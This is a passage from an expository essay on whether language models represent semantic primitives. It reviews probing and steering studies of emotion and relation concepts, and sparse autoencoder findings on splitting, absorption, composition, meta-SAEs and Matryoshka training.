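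The claim about selectivity may matter more than the claim about strength, because steering can change the tone of a text and also damage it. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering along an axis from joy to anger. All three raters, who did not know which texts were which, agreed that the tone had moved as intended. The joyful texts stayed fluent, but the angry ones became garbled profanity. Whether "twice as selectively" rules out this kind of damage depends on how the study measured selectivity.

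### GOOD, BAD and general pleasantness

Nearly every explication of an emotion contains GOOD or BAD. Steering a model's activations along the direction for GOOD should make its output happier even if the model doesn't represent emotions as combinations of parts, because on almost any theory, emotions differ largely in how pleasant they are.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions, which left one vector per emotion. They also removed the main patterns found in emotionally neutral text. Then they computed the principal components of the 171 vectors, which are the directions along which the vectors differ most.

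The first component accounts for 26% of the variation and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. Its correlation with people's ratings of pleasantness is 0.81 across the 45 emotions rated in an earlier psychological study. The second accounts for 15% and has a correlation of 0.66 with arousal, the intensity of the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues are not surprised by this and expect a much simpler language model to show something similar.

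A direction for GOOD minus BAD would presumably lie close to the first component, and steering along it would shift dozens of emotions at once. That would look like strong control of emotion by a prime. But 59% of the variation lies outside the first two components, and the primes face a harder test there. Anger, guilt and sadness are all unpleasant, so GOOD and BAD cannot tell them apart. In simplified form, NSM would separate them like this:

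| Emotion | Simplified explication |
|---|---|
| Anger | this someone did something bad; because of this, I want to do something bad to this someone |
| Guilt | I did something bad; because of this, I feel something bad |
| Sadness | something bad happened; I know I can't do anything because of this |

One test would be to remove from the direction for WANT the part that pleasantness and arousal can reproduce, as Tak and colleagues did for their appraisals, and steer with what is left. If the output still moved from sadness towards anger, WANT would have an effect beyond those of pleasantness and arousal. If the effect disappeared, the original direction had worked through pleasantness.

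Steering with one prime at a time, even if it gave clean results, would test NSM's vocabulary but not its grammar. Anger and guilt, for example, both involve someone doing something bad, and they differ mainly in who did it. Adding more BAD or DO to an activation does not specify who did it.

Claude's emotion vectors also show that steering results are weak evidence about which concepts are basic. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.85 with how well each vector had predicted Claude's choices beforehand. This is stronger evidence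 that Claude uses the vectors than a change in emotional tone would be, because Claude was choosing between activities, not emotion words. Yet NSM treats *blissful* as a complex concept that needs an explication of several lines. Researchers can also extract such vectors from small models. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, obtained a set of 21 from each of twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

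### Would 65 other words do as well?

The primes are mostly short, common words, so a probe that separates them from other vocabulary could succeed just by detecting word frequency, which can be read from activations. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how common each token is from the activations of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, two open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The probes remained accurate late into the models' training.

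The natural control is a set of other word lists, each as long as the list of primes. For each prime, a researcher would choose a word that NSM does not count as basic but that is about as common, about as pleasant and the same part of speech. *Need* could stand in for WANT, *ask* for SAY, *nice* for GOOD and *old* for BIG. She would then train the same probes and run the same steering tests on every list. If she scores the primes by their best-performing direction, she must score the control words the same way.

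With *n* control lists, of which *c* score at least as well as the primes, the chance of the primes ranking so high if they were nothing special is

*p* = (1 + *c*) / (1 + *n*).

If 4 of 99 lists matched the primes, *p* would be 5/100, or 0.05. If 40 did, the experiment would show only that common words make useful directions, which is already widely accepted.

NSM would explain *need* partly through other primes, so a *need* direction might work well because it contains some of them. Replacing every prime with a close neighbour is therefore a much harder test for NSM than replacing them with unrelated words, and a researcher should run both. The primes should clearly outperform the unrelated words. They should outperform close neighbours mainly by helping with a wider range of concepts. For example, *need* may steer a few emotions as well as WANT does, but WANT should also help with *envious*,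 *lie* and *watch*. The difference between primes and neighbours may be small, since work on dictionary MinSets shows that many different sets of words can serve equally well as the starting point for defining the rest.

The abstract of the primes study mentions a comparison with appraisals but not with matched words. Without a matched-word comparison, the study's first claim, that the primes are recoverable, is weak evidence for NSM.

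### The word or the concept?

A probe trained on sentences that contain *want* can score highly by recognising the word alone. Primes with more than one English word in Griffith University's chart can be used to check for this. *Other* and *else* both express OTHER, and *I* and *me* both express I. A probe for OTHER trained only on *other* should also respond to *else*. Words with several meanings allow a second check. A probe for KIND should respond to "a kind of bird" but not to "a kind nurse", and a probe for CAN should not respond to "a can of soup".

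Sofroniew and colleagues ran similar checks on their emotion vectors. In one, a user tells Claude about taking Tylenol, feeling great and wanting more. Two versions of the message differ only in the dose, 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. Early layers hardly distinguish them, but in later layers the vector for "terrified" is much more active for the dangerous dose, although neither message contains a word for fear. In a check on negation, early layers respond almost equally at the emotion word itself whether the user is feeling the emotion or *not* feeling it, and later layers distinguish the two. A probe for a prime might likewise detect the word in an early layer and the concept only in a later one, so anyone claiming that WANT is recoverable should specify the layer.

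High accuracy on held-out examples doesn't establish that a probe has found a general representation of a concept. In another experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a character feels, even when the character hides it or talks about something else. On new examples from the same scenarios, the probe was right between 39% and 83% of the time, against 7% by chance. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the strongest responses had little discernible emotion in them. They suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the training data. A search for primes could fail in the same way, producing 65 probes that are accurate on held-out examples but don't detect the primes in ordinary text.

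Steering can also change which words a model produces without changing the concept it represents. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and de Oliveira (2026) found SAE latents, which they call "naming-gates", that make the words for a particular emotion more likely in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Tak and colleagues scored their interventions by which emotion label the model was about to produce, so a direction that only raises the probability of the word *anger* would count as making the model treat the situation as an angry one. A better measure would be whether the intervention changes what the character does next.

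### What an interchangeable explication shows

The third claim of the primes study is that a model treats a prime-based explication and the corresponding emotion as interchangeable. If the model continued a story in the same way whether the story said "Ann was angry" or gave the explication of *angry*, the explication would pass NSM's usual test of substitution.

But a decent dictionary definition might pass too. So might "Ann felt the way you feel when someone scratches your car", which is hardly an analysis and relies on *scratches* and *car*, neither of them a prime. The result also does not show whether the model breaks *angry* down into primes. A model that did would treat the word and its explication alike, but so would one that reads the explication, recognises the situation as anger and then uses a single, undivided concept of anger. Tak and colleagues' models did the second with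 descriptions of events written by people who had no knowledge of NSM.

The test would be more demanding if it compared the explication with three substitutes: an ordinary definition of the same length, the explication of a similar emotion, and the original explication with its roles swapped, so that "I did something bad to this someone" replaces "this someone did something bad to me". If primes and their arrangement matter, the original explication should do better than all three.

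Baartmans and colleagues trained small models that wrote better explications than GPT-4o, but their experiments examined only the models' behaviour. Skill at writing explications evidently depends on practice with the format, and a model can acquire it long after learning what the words mean. The trained models do give researchers more explications to test, which is useful because experts have written relatively few.

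*Faithful by Definition* (Xing and Cambria, 2026) shows what real dependence on primes would look like. Its parser is trained to turn a description of an event into a short NSM script with twelve slots. A fixed list of rules, copied from published definitions of emotion words, then assigns an emotion label from the script alone, so the label depends on the script by construction. If a rule requires WANT and the script lacks it, the label changes, and anyone can check why. Nobody has that assurance about a language model's activations, and even in this system it covers only the rules, since the parser is itself a trained network. On a small held-out set, the system was right 33% of the time, and 48% when it could decline to answer, which Xing and Cambria regard as not significantly different from an ordinary classifier.

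### Opposites and kinds

NSM's list includes KIND and THE SAME, and a dog is a kind of animal. Researchers have looked for relations like these without NSM in mind. For *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) took 1,000 word pairs from WordNet for each of four relations, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair into bland sentences such as "A and B are connected" and trained a linear probe to identify which of the five groups the pair came from. No word appeared in both the training and test pairs, which rules out the simplest kind of memorisation. Random guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

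They then turned to SAEs. For each relation they selected the latents to which the probe gave most weight, 256 of them for Llama 3.1 8B. They injected these latents into the activations of unrelated pairs, and removed them from pairs that did have the relation. All figures are percentages:

| Relation | Pythia-70M, best layer | GPT-2, best layer | Llama 3.1 8B, best layer | Llama: gained by injecting | Llama: lost by removing |
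|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite (*happy*, *sad*) | 68 | 73 | 98 | 79 | 62 |
| More specific (*dog*, *beagle*) | 58 | 64 | 84 | 75 | 41 |
| More general (*dog*, *animal*) | 54 | 56 | 75 | 69 | 35 |
| Same meaning (*happy*, *joyful*) | 49 | 54 | 74 | 66 | 24 |

The last two columns measure changes in the probe's answers, not whether Llama uses these latents. "Gained" is the increase in the share of unrelated pairs that the probe assigned to the relation, and "lost" is the share of genuine pairs that it stopped assigning to it. Diera and Scherp explicitly make no claim about the words Llama then produces. The test is also partly circular. They chose the latents because the probe relied on them, so it is not very surprising that changing them altered the probe's answers. Changing random sets of latents of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect, which confirms that the selection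 worked but doesn't show whether Llama itself uses the selected latents.

The 256 latents are under 1% of the SAE's 32,768, but if KIND were a single feature of Llama that the SAE had found, one latent might have been enough.

A relation like KIND also has a direction, since a dog is a kind of animal but an animal is not a kind of dog. Diera and Scherp tested whether the probe had learned this direction by reversing the two words in each sentence and exchanging the labels. In Llama, accuracy fell from 88% to 81% on "more general" pairs and from 89% to 65% on "more specific" pairs. The pattern was similar in the two smaller models. The probe had apparently learned that two words are related more reliably than it had learned which one is more general. Its accuracy also depended on the wording of the sentence. Averaged over layers and relations, accuracy in Llama dropped from 72% to 47% when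 "A occurs with B" replaced the sentences used in training, though it dropped much less in the best layers.

Even if a probe could identify opposites and synonyms, this would be ambiguous evidence for primitives. In Katz's theory, these relations follow from the words' semantic markers. Two words are opposites, for example, because their markers clash. But a model might compute the relation from shared parts or store it as a fact about each pair of words, and the probe's accuracy would be the same either way.

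### Wings and passengers

Aeroplanes generally have wings and passengers, but only the wings are there because they are aeroplanes. Psychologists call having wings a principled property and having passengers a statistical one. Some, notably Sandeep Prasada, have argued that people cannot learn this distinction from associations and must have it built in, which would make it a conceptual primitive.

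*Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction* (Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2024) tested whether language models learn this distinction from text. First, 84 people rated 208 statements from −3 (completely false) to 3 (completely true). "Airplanes have wings" scored 2.9, and 2.6 when "because they are airplanes" was added. "Airplanes have passengers" fell from 1.8 to 0.6 with the same words added. The difference remained after controlling for how common people thought each property was.

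In six older models, including BERT and GPT-2, Hu and colleagues measured how similar the vector for a word like *airplanes* was to the vector for each property. Principled properties were more similar, but they also tend to be more common, and the difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. The researchers then gave the rating task directly to two newer models. After the same adjustment, GPT-3.5's ratings barely distinguished the two kinds of property (*t* = 2.05), while GPT-4's distinguished them clearly (*t* = 5.18).

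The results don't establish that the distinction appeared somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-4, because GPT-2 was tested by comparing vectors and GPT-4 by asking it questions. Comparing vectors can also miss information that a model contains. Diera and Scherp found that vector similarity in GPT-2 barely separated synonyms from opposites after the first layer, while a linear probe on the same model identified opposites 73% of the time. Hu and colleagues improved the measure by first removing the patterns that all the vectors share, but GPT-2 may still contain information about principled properties that a probe would find and a similarity score misses. GPT-4 has only been shown to give the right answers, and looking for the distinction in its activations would require access that OpenAI does not offer.

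The experiment does contribute an example of a good control. "Principled" and "common" are entangled in the same way as WANT and "mental", or GOOD and "pleasant". Hu and colleagues measured prevalence separately and checked how much of the effect of "principled" remained after accounting for it. Six models that had seemed to make the distinction were responding to little more than prevalence.

### Readable before it is useful

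A probe's success at the end of training does not show whether anything in training pushed the model to learn the concept. Wang and colleagues tracked 12 properties across 19 training checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. None of the properties is a proposed primitive, but two are fairly close: the broad semantic classes of nouns and of verbs, such as verbs of motion and verbs of communication.

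At each point, Wang and colleagues measured how sensitive the model's next-word predictions were to small changes along the directions that a probe had found. They divided those directions' share of the total sensitivity by the share that the same number of random directions would get, and took the base-2 logarithm. For example, ten random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions should get about 1%, so if the probe's ten directions get 4%, the score is log₂(4/1) = 2. They then subtracted the score for a probe trained on random labels, and called the difference Concept Energy. If the random-label probe's directions get 2%, its score is 1 and the Concept Energy is 2 − 1 = 1.

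From step 64 of training onwards, Concept Energy in Pythia-1B was positive in all measurements for classes of nouns and in 90% of those for classes of verbs. It first peaked before the probe improved fastest in 11 of the 12 tasks for Pythia-410M and 9 of the 12 for Pythia-1B. But when Wang and colleagues replaced the first peak with the point by which half of the total had accumulated, that point came before the probe's fastest improvement in only 4 tasks for each model. They also warn against citing Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a concept.

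Their most useful result here comes from a probe trained on Pythia-410M to predict, from the words before a verb, whether the verb should be singular or plural. The probe improved fastest around step 300 of the model's training, while the model's own ability to prefer the correct form improved fastest around step 1,400. Between those steps, a researcher using the probe could have concluded that the model represents grammatical number, even though its verb choices had yet to catch up. Some of the probe's early success was also easy to achieve, since a method that looked only at the last word before the verb was right 85% of the time, compared with 93% for the probe later in training.

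The same approach could test whether the prime WANT becomes readable before *envious*, as it should if a model builds *envious* partly from WANT. Because *want* is also much more common than *envious*, the test would need control words that are as common as *want* but do not appear in the explication of *envious*.

### Which of the five requirements do these tests reach?

The last requirement is that the model's computation depends on the proposed primitives. The primes study reports an effect of steering on one model, and Sofroniew and colleagues have shown convincingly that directions for emotions can influence what Claude Sonnet 4.5 chooses. But adding WANT to an activation shows only that the model can respond to it. Testing whether the model ordinarily depends on WANT requires removing it. Diera and Scherp did remove latents, but they measured the effect on a probe.

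The same tools could test whether a model reuses a primitive across concepts. If the model reuses WANT, a single direction for it, found without using any emotion words, should help to steer anger, envy and hope. It should also matter for *lie* and *watch*, which are not emotions. Success with the emotions alone could also come from a direction that represents some general feature of feelings.

The claim about interchangeable explications is relevant to completeness, but only through the model's behaviour. The corresponding test on activations would need control words too. A mixture of the primes' directions should account for the activation at *angry* better than an equally large mixture of the control words' directions.

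None of these experiments could show how many primitives there are or whether any of them is irreducible, because every list of proposed primitives came from outside the models. The relations came from WordNet, the appraisals from psychologists, and the primes from NSM.

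## Do sparse autoencoders settle on a small set of basic units?

An SAE needs no outside list of concepts, so if a model builds its concepts from a small set of parts, an SAE might recover them. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) thought it natural to suppose that there is a "basic set" of meaningful directions from which more complex ones can be built. They left open whether models consist of such directions or whether these are just a convenient description.

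The researcher chooses the dictionary size, so a single SAE cannot show whether SAEs settle on a small set of basic units. Comparing SAEs of different sizes is more informative. If a model had exactly 5,000 basic units, dictionaries of 10,000 and 100,000 latents should both contain those 5,000, and the remaining latents should add little.

### From 512 latents to 34 million

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, and examined one with 4,096 latents in detail. In 2024 Anthropic trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* gives their sizes as 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In a new edition of the Anthropic study, Templeton and colleagues (2026) report that they used scaling laws, which predict how much a bigger network or longer training will improve the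 result, to help choose their settings. The sizes therefore reflect what was worth training on the available computers. Researchers outside Anthropic often use much smaller SAEs. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), stopped at 131,072 latents, the size of Bricken and colleagues' largest SAE in 2023.

Bigger dictionaries mostly add rarer and narrower latents. Templeton and colleagues found that the dictionary size needed to give a concept its own latent is related to how often the concept occurs in text. Their larger SAEs had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. A smaller SAE had a broad latent for San Francisco, while a larger one had separate latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio near its latent for the Golden Gate Bridge.

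This growth alone is not evidence against primitives, because a dictionary of 34 million latents could contain all 65 semantic primes along with millions of names and places. But the primes would have to remain in the dictionary as it grows, and general latents often don't.

### Splitting and absorption

Sometimes several narrow latents in a large SAE replace one broad latent in a small SAE, which researchers call splitting. In an example from Bricken's work, cited by Leask and colleagues, a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, and a larger SAE had three, for the letters, the digits and encoded text. Splitting is harmless if a researcher can recognise the pieces and put them back together, but the general concept may no longer have its own latent. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima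 and colleagues, 2025) describes how a latent for punctuation can split into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, each of which contains the punctuation direction but does not represent punctuation in general.

Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent is still there. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that activates on words beginning with S. It does so consistently enough that a researcher might label it "starts with S" without checking further, but it does not activate on *short*, which has its own latent.

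Chanin and colleagues found that the activation still contained the information about the first letter, but the SAE had encoded it in the *short* latent. They trained a probe for "starts with S" and compared its direction with those of the two latents. The *short* latent points only slightly in the probe's direction, about a fifth as much as the main latent does. But it is about five times as active on the word *short*, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S". Removing this latent's contribution had by far the largest effect on Gemma's ability to name the first letter. The effect was no longer significant when they took the probe's direction out of the latent before removing it.

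They reproduced the problem by training an SAE with four latents on artificial data containing four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made one feature, present 5% of the time, occur only alongside another that was present 25% of the time. The SAE now had one latent for the common feature without the rare one, and another for the two together. This describes every input just as accurately as the correct solution, but uses one active latent instead of two when both features are present. Absorption can therefore occur even when the SAE has the right number of latents.

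Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds for Gemma 2 2B and others for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in SAEs with fewer latents active at a time. All these tests concern spelling, which is useful because the right answers are undisputed.

Primes probably have the same problem. If NSM is right, WANT is always part of the meaning of *envious*, just as *short* always begins with S. Training would then favour an *envious* latent that includes the WANT direction and a WANT latent that does not activate on *envious*. A researcher who tested the WANT latent for reuse would find it inactive on words whose explications contain WANT, and might wrongly conclude that the model has no such primitive. A better test would be to check whether the latents for *lied*, *envious* and *watched* all point partly in the same direction, and then remove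 that shared part, as Chanin and colleagues did with *short*.

### Why larger dictionaries favour combinations

In composition, an SAE has one latent for two concepts that often occur together, even though neither implies the other. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine, one for each combination, and use only one for the blue square.

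Suppose that the six directions are at right angles and have length one, and that a blue square contains blue and square at a strength of 1 each. On the axes for blue and square, its activation is (1, 1). Before weighting by λ, the penalty works out as follows:

| | Six basic latents | Nine composite latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active for a blue square | blue, square | blue square |
| Directions | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
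| Values | 1 and 1 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Penalty | 2 | 1.41 |

Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the composite latents whenever the dictionary is large enough to hold them, as it did with the latent for malice. With only six latents, an SAE would have to leave out three of the nine combinations, so training favours the basic solution instead. The larger dictionary therefore gives a lower loss, but its latents match the six units that generated the data less closely.

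The sparsity penalty favors a single combined latent more strongly as the number of parts increases. The explication of *lie* uses at least eight primes. If eight primes each had strength 1 and lay at right angles, the penalty would be 8 for separate latents and √8, about 2.83, for a single *lie* latent. An SAE with tens of thousands of latents has room for one per common word, so even if a model did build *lie* from primes, its SAE could still have latents that mostly represent whole words.

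The calculation depends on blue and square always having the same relative strength. If the activation is (2, 1) instead, the composite latent's best reconstruction is (1.5, 1.5), with a squared error of 0.5. With λ at 0.1, the composite solution has a total loss of about 0.71 and the basic one 0.30, so variation in strength favours the basic units. Colours that occur without a shape also favour them, since no mixture of coloured shapes gives plain blue.

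### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues used a method called stitching to find out how much of a larger SAE's dictionary is new and how much repeats a smaller one's. They add a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information the smaller SAE missed, and they call it novel. If the reconstruction gets worse, the stitched SAE includes the same information twice, and the latent should instead replace one or more of the smaller SAE's latents.

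Testing every combination would take too long, so they used a shortcut. In GPT-2 small, a latent was usually novel if its direction had a dot product below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE. They compared the SAE of 1,536 latents with the one of 768 and found 657 novel latents in the larger one. One responds to the phrase "make sure", and its highest dot product with any latent in the smaller SAE was only about 0.3. The smaller SAE was indeed worse at reconstructing activations where this phrase occurred.

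They followed four doublings in this way, from 768 latents to 12,288. Adding the novel latents and then swapping the others turned each dictionary into the next, and on average both steps improved the reconstruction. The same procedure worked between two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, though with a threshold of 0.4. The full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small shows no natural stopping point:

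| Dictionary size | Average number active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The last doubling of dictionary size still reduced the error by about 6%. The improvement should have stopped once a dictionary contained every basic unit, but it didn't stop at any size tested. The slowdown is consistent with a model that has a few thousand widely used directions and a long tail of rare ones, but also with a model that has no basic directions at all.

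Some of the latents that replaced old ones resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary. Composition can explain this, but splitting, which turns one latent into many, cannot. A blue-square latent, for example, would resemble both the blue latent and the square latent.

### Taking "Einstein" apart

If large dictionaries contain composites, it should be possible to break them down. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the latents' directions instead of the model's activations. It approximated each of the 49,152 directions in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries by combining about four of 2,304 meta-latents. This explained 55.47% of the variance among the directions.

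The parts are often easy to interpret. A latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. One for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To test this on more than a few examples, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to choose the matching latent from five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, against 20% expected by chance. The test was fairly easy, though, because the four wrong answers were random latents. "Science, famous people, German" would be enough to tell the Einstein latent from an unrelated one, but perhaps not from one for Max Planck.

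These results count strongly against treating the latents of a large SAE as atoms, and suggest that many of them combine directions from a smaller set. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of another random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so 55% is far more than chance would produce. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, even though the two procedures are quite different. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest match from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse.

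However, the units on these lists are not conceptually simple. "Scientist" and "Californian cities" are complex concepts, and beginning with a capital E is not part of the meaning of *Einstein*. The meta-latents meet the requirement of reuse much better than the requirement of irreducibility. The lists also do not show that GPT-2 combines these parts when it processes the name.

### The other 45%

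When meta-latents explain 55% of a latent's direction, their best mixture still points about 42 degrees away from the latent. That gap is large if the aim is a complete analysis, and it could have several causes.

The limit on the number of parts may be too tight. Einstein's list has six entries, while the average direction had about four. A meta-SAE with more meta-latents, or with more of them active at once, would explain more, but it could do so even if the directions had no real parts. The SAE's directions are also estimates, so some of what the meta-SAE failed to explain may be estimation error. The meta-SAE was also trained on only 49,152 examples, very few for an autoencoder.

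The remainder may be real and specific to each concept, which is the most interesting possibility. Katz and Fodor's theory has this form, with markers for the parts of a meaning that are shared and a distinguisher for the rest. Einstein would share "scientist" and "German" with Planck and differ from him in the remainder. NSM's claim that meanings can be analyzed exhaustively would then fail for GPT-2. Einstein is a harsh test, though, because NSM is a theory of word meanings and not of individual people. It would be fairer to train a meta-SAE only on latents for words with published explications.

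A researcher could also subtract the meta-latents from the Einstein direction, steer GPT-2 with the remainder, and see whether the output moves towards Einstein specifically. If it did, the remainder would contain information about Einstein. If the same happened with latents from a second SAE, error in the first SAE could not fully explain the remainder.

Repeating the procedure would not necessarily lead to an inventory of basic units. The first step reduced the dictionary by a factor of about 21. At that rate, a second step would leave 108 units and a third would leave 5, so the list would pass close to NSM's 65 through arithmetic alone. If each step also explained 55% of the previous list, two steps would explain roughly 31% of the original directions and three steps 17%, so the list would get shorter partly by leaving more out.

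If sparse autoencoders reached a set of basic units at some level, further meta-SAEs would explain little more of those units than of random directions, because the units would have nothing left in common. Mixtures of the units would also account for nearly all of the levels above. Leask and colleagues found neither, and they say they are uncertain whether such units exist.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

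If larger dictionaries lose general latents because training rewards narrower ones, a different training objective might keep them. Bussmann and colleagues put several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. In their main experiment, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct each activation by themselves. The first 6,144 have to do the same, then the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all 65,536. If *ĥ*ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents, the main part of the loss is the sum over the five sizes:

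*L* = Σₘ ‖*h* − *ĥ*ₘ‖²

In the example of colours and shapes, a dictionary could have 15 latents, with the first six also required to reconstruct the inputs without the other nine. If those six are the basic colours and shapes, they reconstruct all nine combinations exactly, and the other latents are not needed. If they are composites, they miss three combinations and the loss is higher. The loss now favours the basic units even though the dictionary has room for every combination.

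But the example works because the first group has six latents. If it had nine, all the composites would fit and the old incentive would return. The researcher still has to choose the group sizes, and nobody knows whether 2,048 is above or below the number of basic units in Gemma. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing the sizes at random during training, which avoids committing to one set of boundaries, but the results on Gemma were similar or slightly worse.

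They compared the nested design with BatchTopK, an ordinary SAE that fixes the average number of active latents but allows some tokens more than others. These results are for dictionaries with about 40 latents active per token:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of activations explained | 72% | 70% |

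That is a large improvement for a small loss of accuracy, though training took about 50% longer. In a smaller experiment, on a model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one for female words such as *she*, *girl* and *Lily*. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, this general latent no longer responded to *Lily*, which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept both the general latent and the one for *Lily*.

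Matryoshka training reduced composition but did not eliminate it. In another set of Gemma SAEs, meta-SAEs a quarter of the size explained 55% of the variance among ordinary latents and 42% among Matryoshka latents. A lower figure means that the latents share less, but 42% is still a lot for units that are supposed to be basic. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also concludes that nesting does not fully fix the faults of SAEs, and proposes further training on top of it.

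The least encouraging result comes from models trained only on chess or Othello, where researchers know which facts about the board an SAE should recover. Matryoshka SAEs did about as well there as other designs, and slightly worse when many latents were active. Bussmann and colleagues give this result less weight because the chess model is small. But few other settings have known answers, and the first-letter tests that favour Matryoshka SAEs involve the kind of hierarchy the design is meant to preserve.

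The early latents are also general in the sense that they help most to reconstruct a wide range of activations, which favours concepts that are common and strongly represented. "Female" and "punctuation" are such concepts, but they aren't primitives. A primitive with a weak direction could end up in a later group or in no group at all.

Other repairs change how an SAE chooses its latents. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes two. One picks latents in sequence, so that each accounts for what the previous ones left over. The other learns the latents together with links between general and specific ones.

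### Do general units return in larger dictionaries?

Peng and colleagues argue that ordinary SAEs may not need such a repair if they are large enough and enough of their latents can be active at once. They assume the linear representation hypothesis, with at most *K* features, or "atoms", present at once. They prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE allowed *K* active latents will recover the most common atoms first and add rarer ones as it grows. General latents that disappear at medium sizes should therefore return at larger ones.

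They tested this on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. The clearest example is the concept "starts with *a*" in the Gemini model. The table shows how often the best latent for it was active on three groups of words:

| Dictionary size | *ab-* words | *ap-* words | *as-* words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
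| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for *ab-*, *ap-* and *as-* had each absorbed part of the general direction. At 131,072, the SAE had room for both the general latent and the specific ones. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, which suggests that too tight a limit on active latents causes much of the splitting. In the example of colours and shapes, an SAE allowed only one active latent has to use composites, but with two it can reconstruct a blue square from its parts at no disadvantage.

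Across the whole dictionary, about 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. Leask's results would suggest much less stability, but a match required a dot product of only 0.7. In the earlier example, "blue" and "blue square" have a dot product of 0.71, so they would count as the same unit. Peng and colleagues also compared when latents are active, which is a better test. If all nine combinations of color and shape are equally common, the activity of "blue" and "blue square" correlates at only 0.5, below their threshold of 0.7. By this measure, 60% of latents in the Gemini SAE and 66% in the Nemotron SAE still had a match at every larger size, so composition of this kind cannot explain most of the stability.

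The theory fits semantic primes less well than it first seems to. To rule out composites, Peng and colleagues assume that all combinations of atoms occur and that their strengths vary freely. But if *envious* always contains the same primes in the same proportions, a single *envious* latent can replace all of them. Their answer to absorption also depends on varying strengths. Suppose that "starts with S" has a strength of 1 and *short* a strength of 2. A *short* latent that contains equal amounts of both would reproduce *short* correctly but give "starts with S" a strength of 2, and the SAE couldn't remove the excess because its latents can only add. In Chanin's artificial data every feature had a strength of 1, so there was no excess.

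Peng and colleagues also use "atom" in a modest sense. They expect more atoms than an activation has dimensions (3,072 for the Gemini model), and probably far more. Their largest Gemini SAE has latents for food, potatoes and hash browns, and for music, jazz and John Coltrane. On their account, a text about hash browns activates all three food latents. The general latents are reused across many texts, and the specific ones add what the general ones leave out. This arrangement again resembles Katz and Fodor's markers and distinguishers more than NSM's 65 primes.

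The experiments also don't establish that the 131,072 latents are themselves indivisible. Peng and colleagues use the latents of the largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms when they break down the latents of smaller SAEs. A meta-SAE trained on the largest SAE's dictionary would be a more direct test, and should explain far less than 55% if the theory is right. The experiment also needs repeating on the token-by-token activations of a language model, where Leask and colleagues found their composites. Peng and colleagues name such activations as the natural next step.

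## Can any one decomposition be shown to be the right one?

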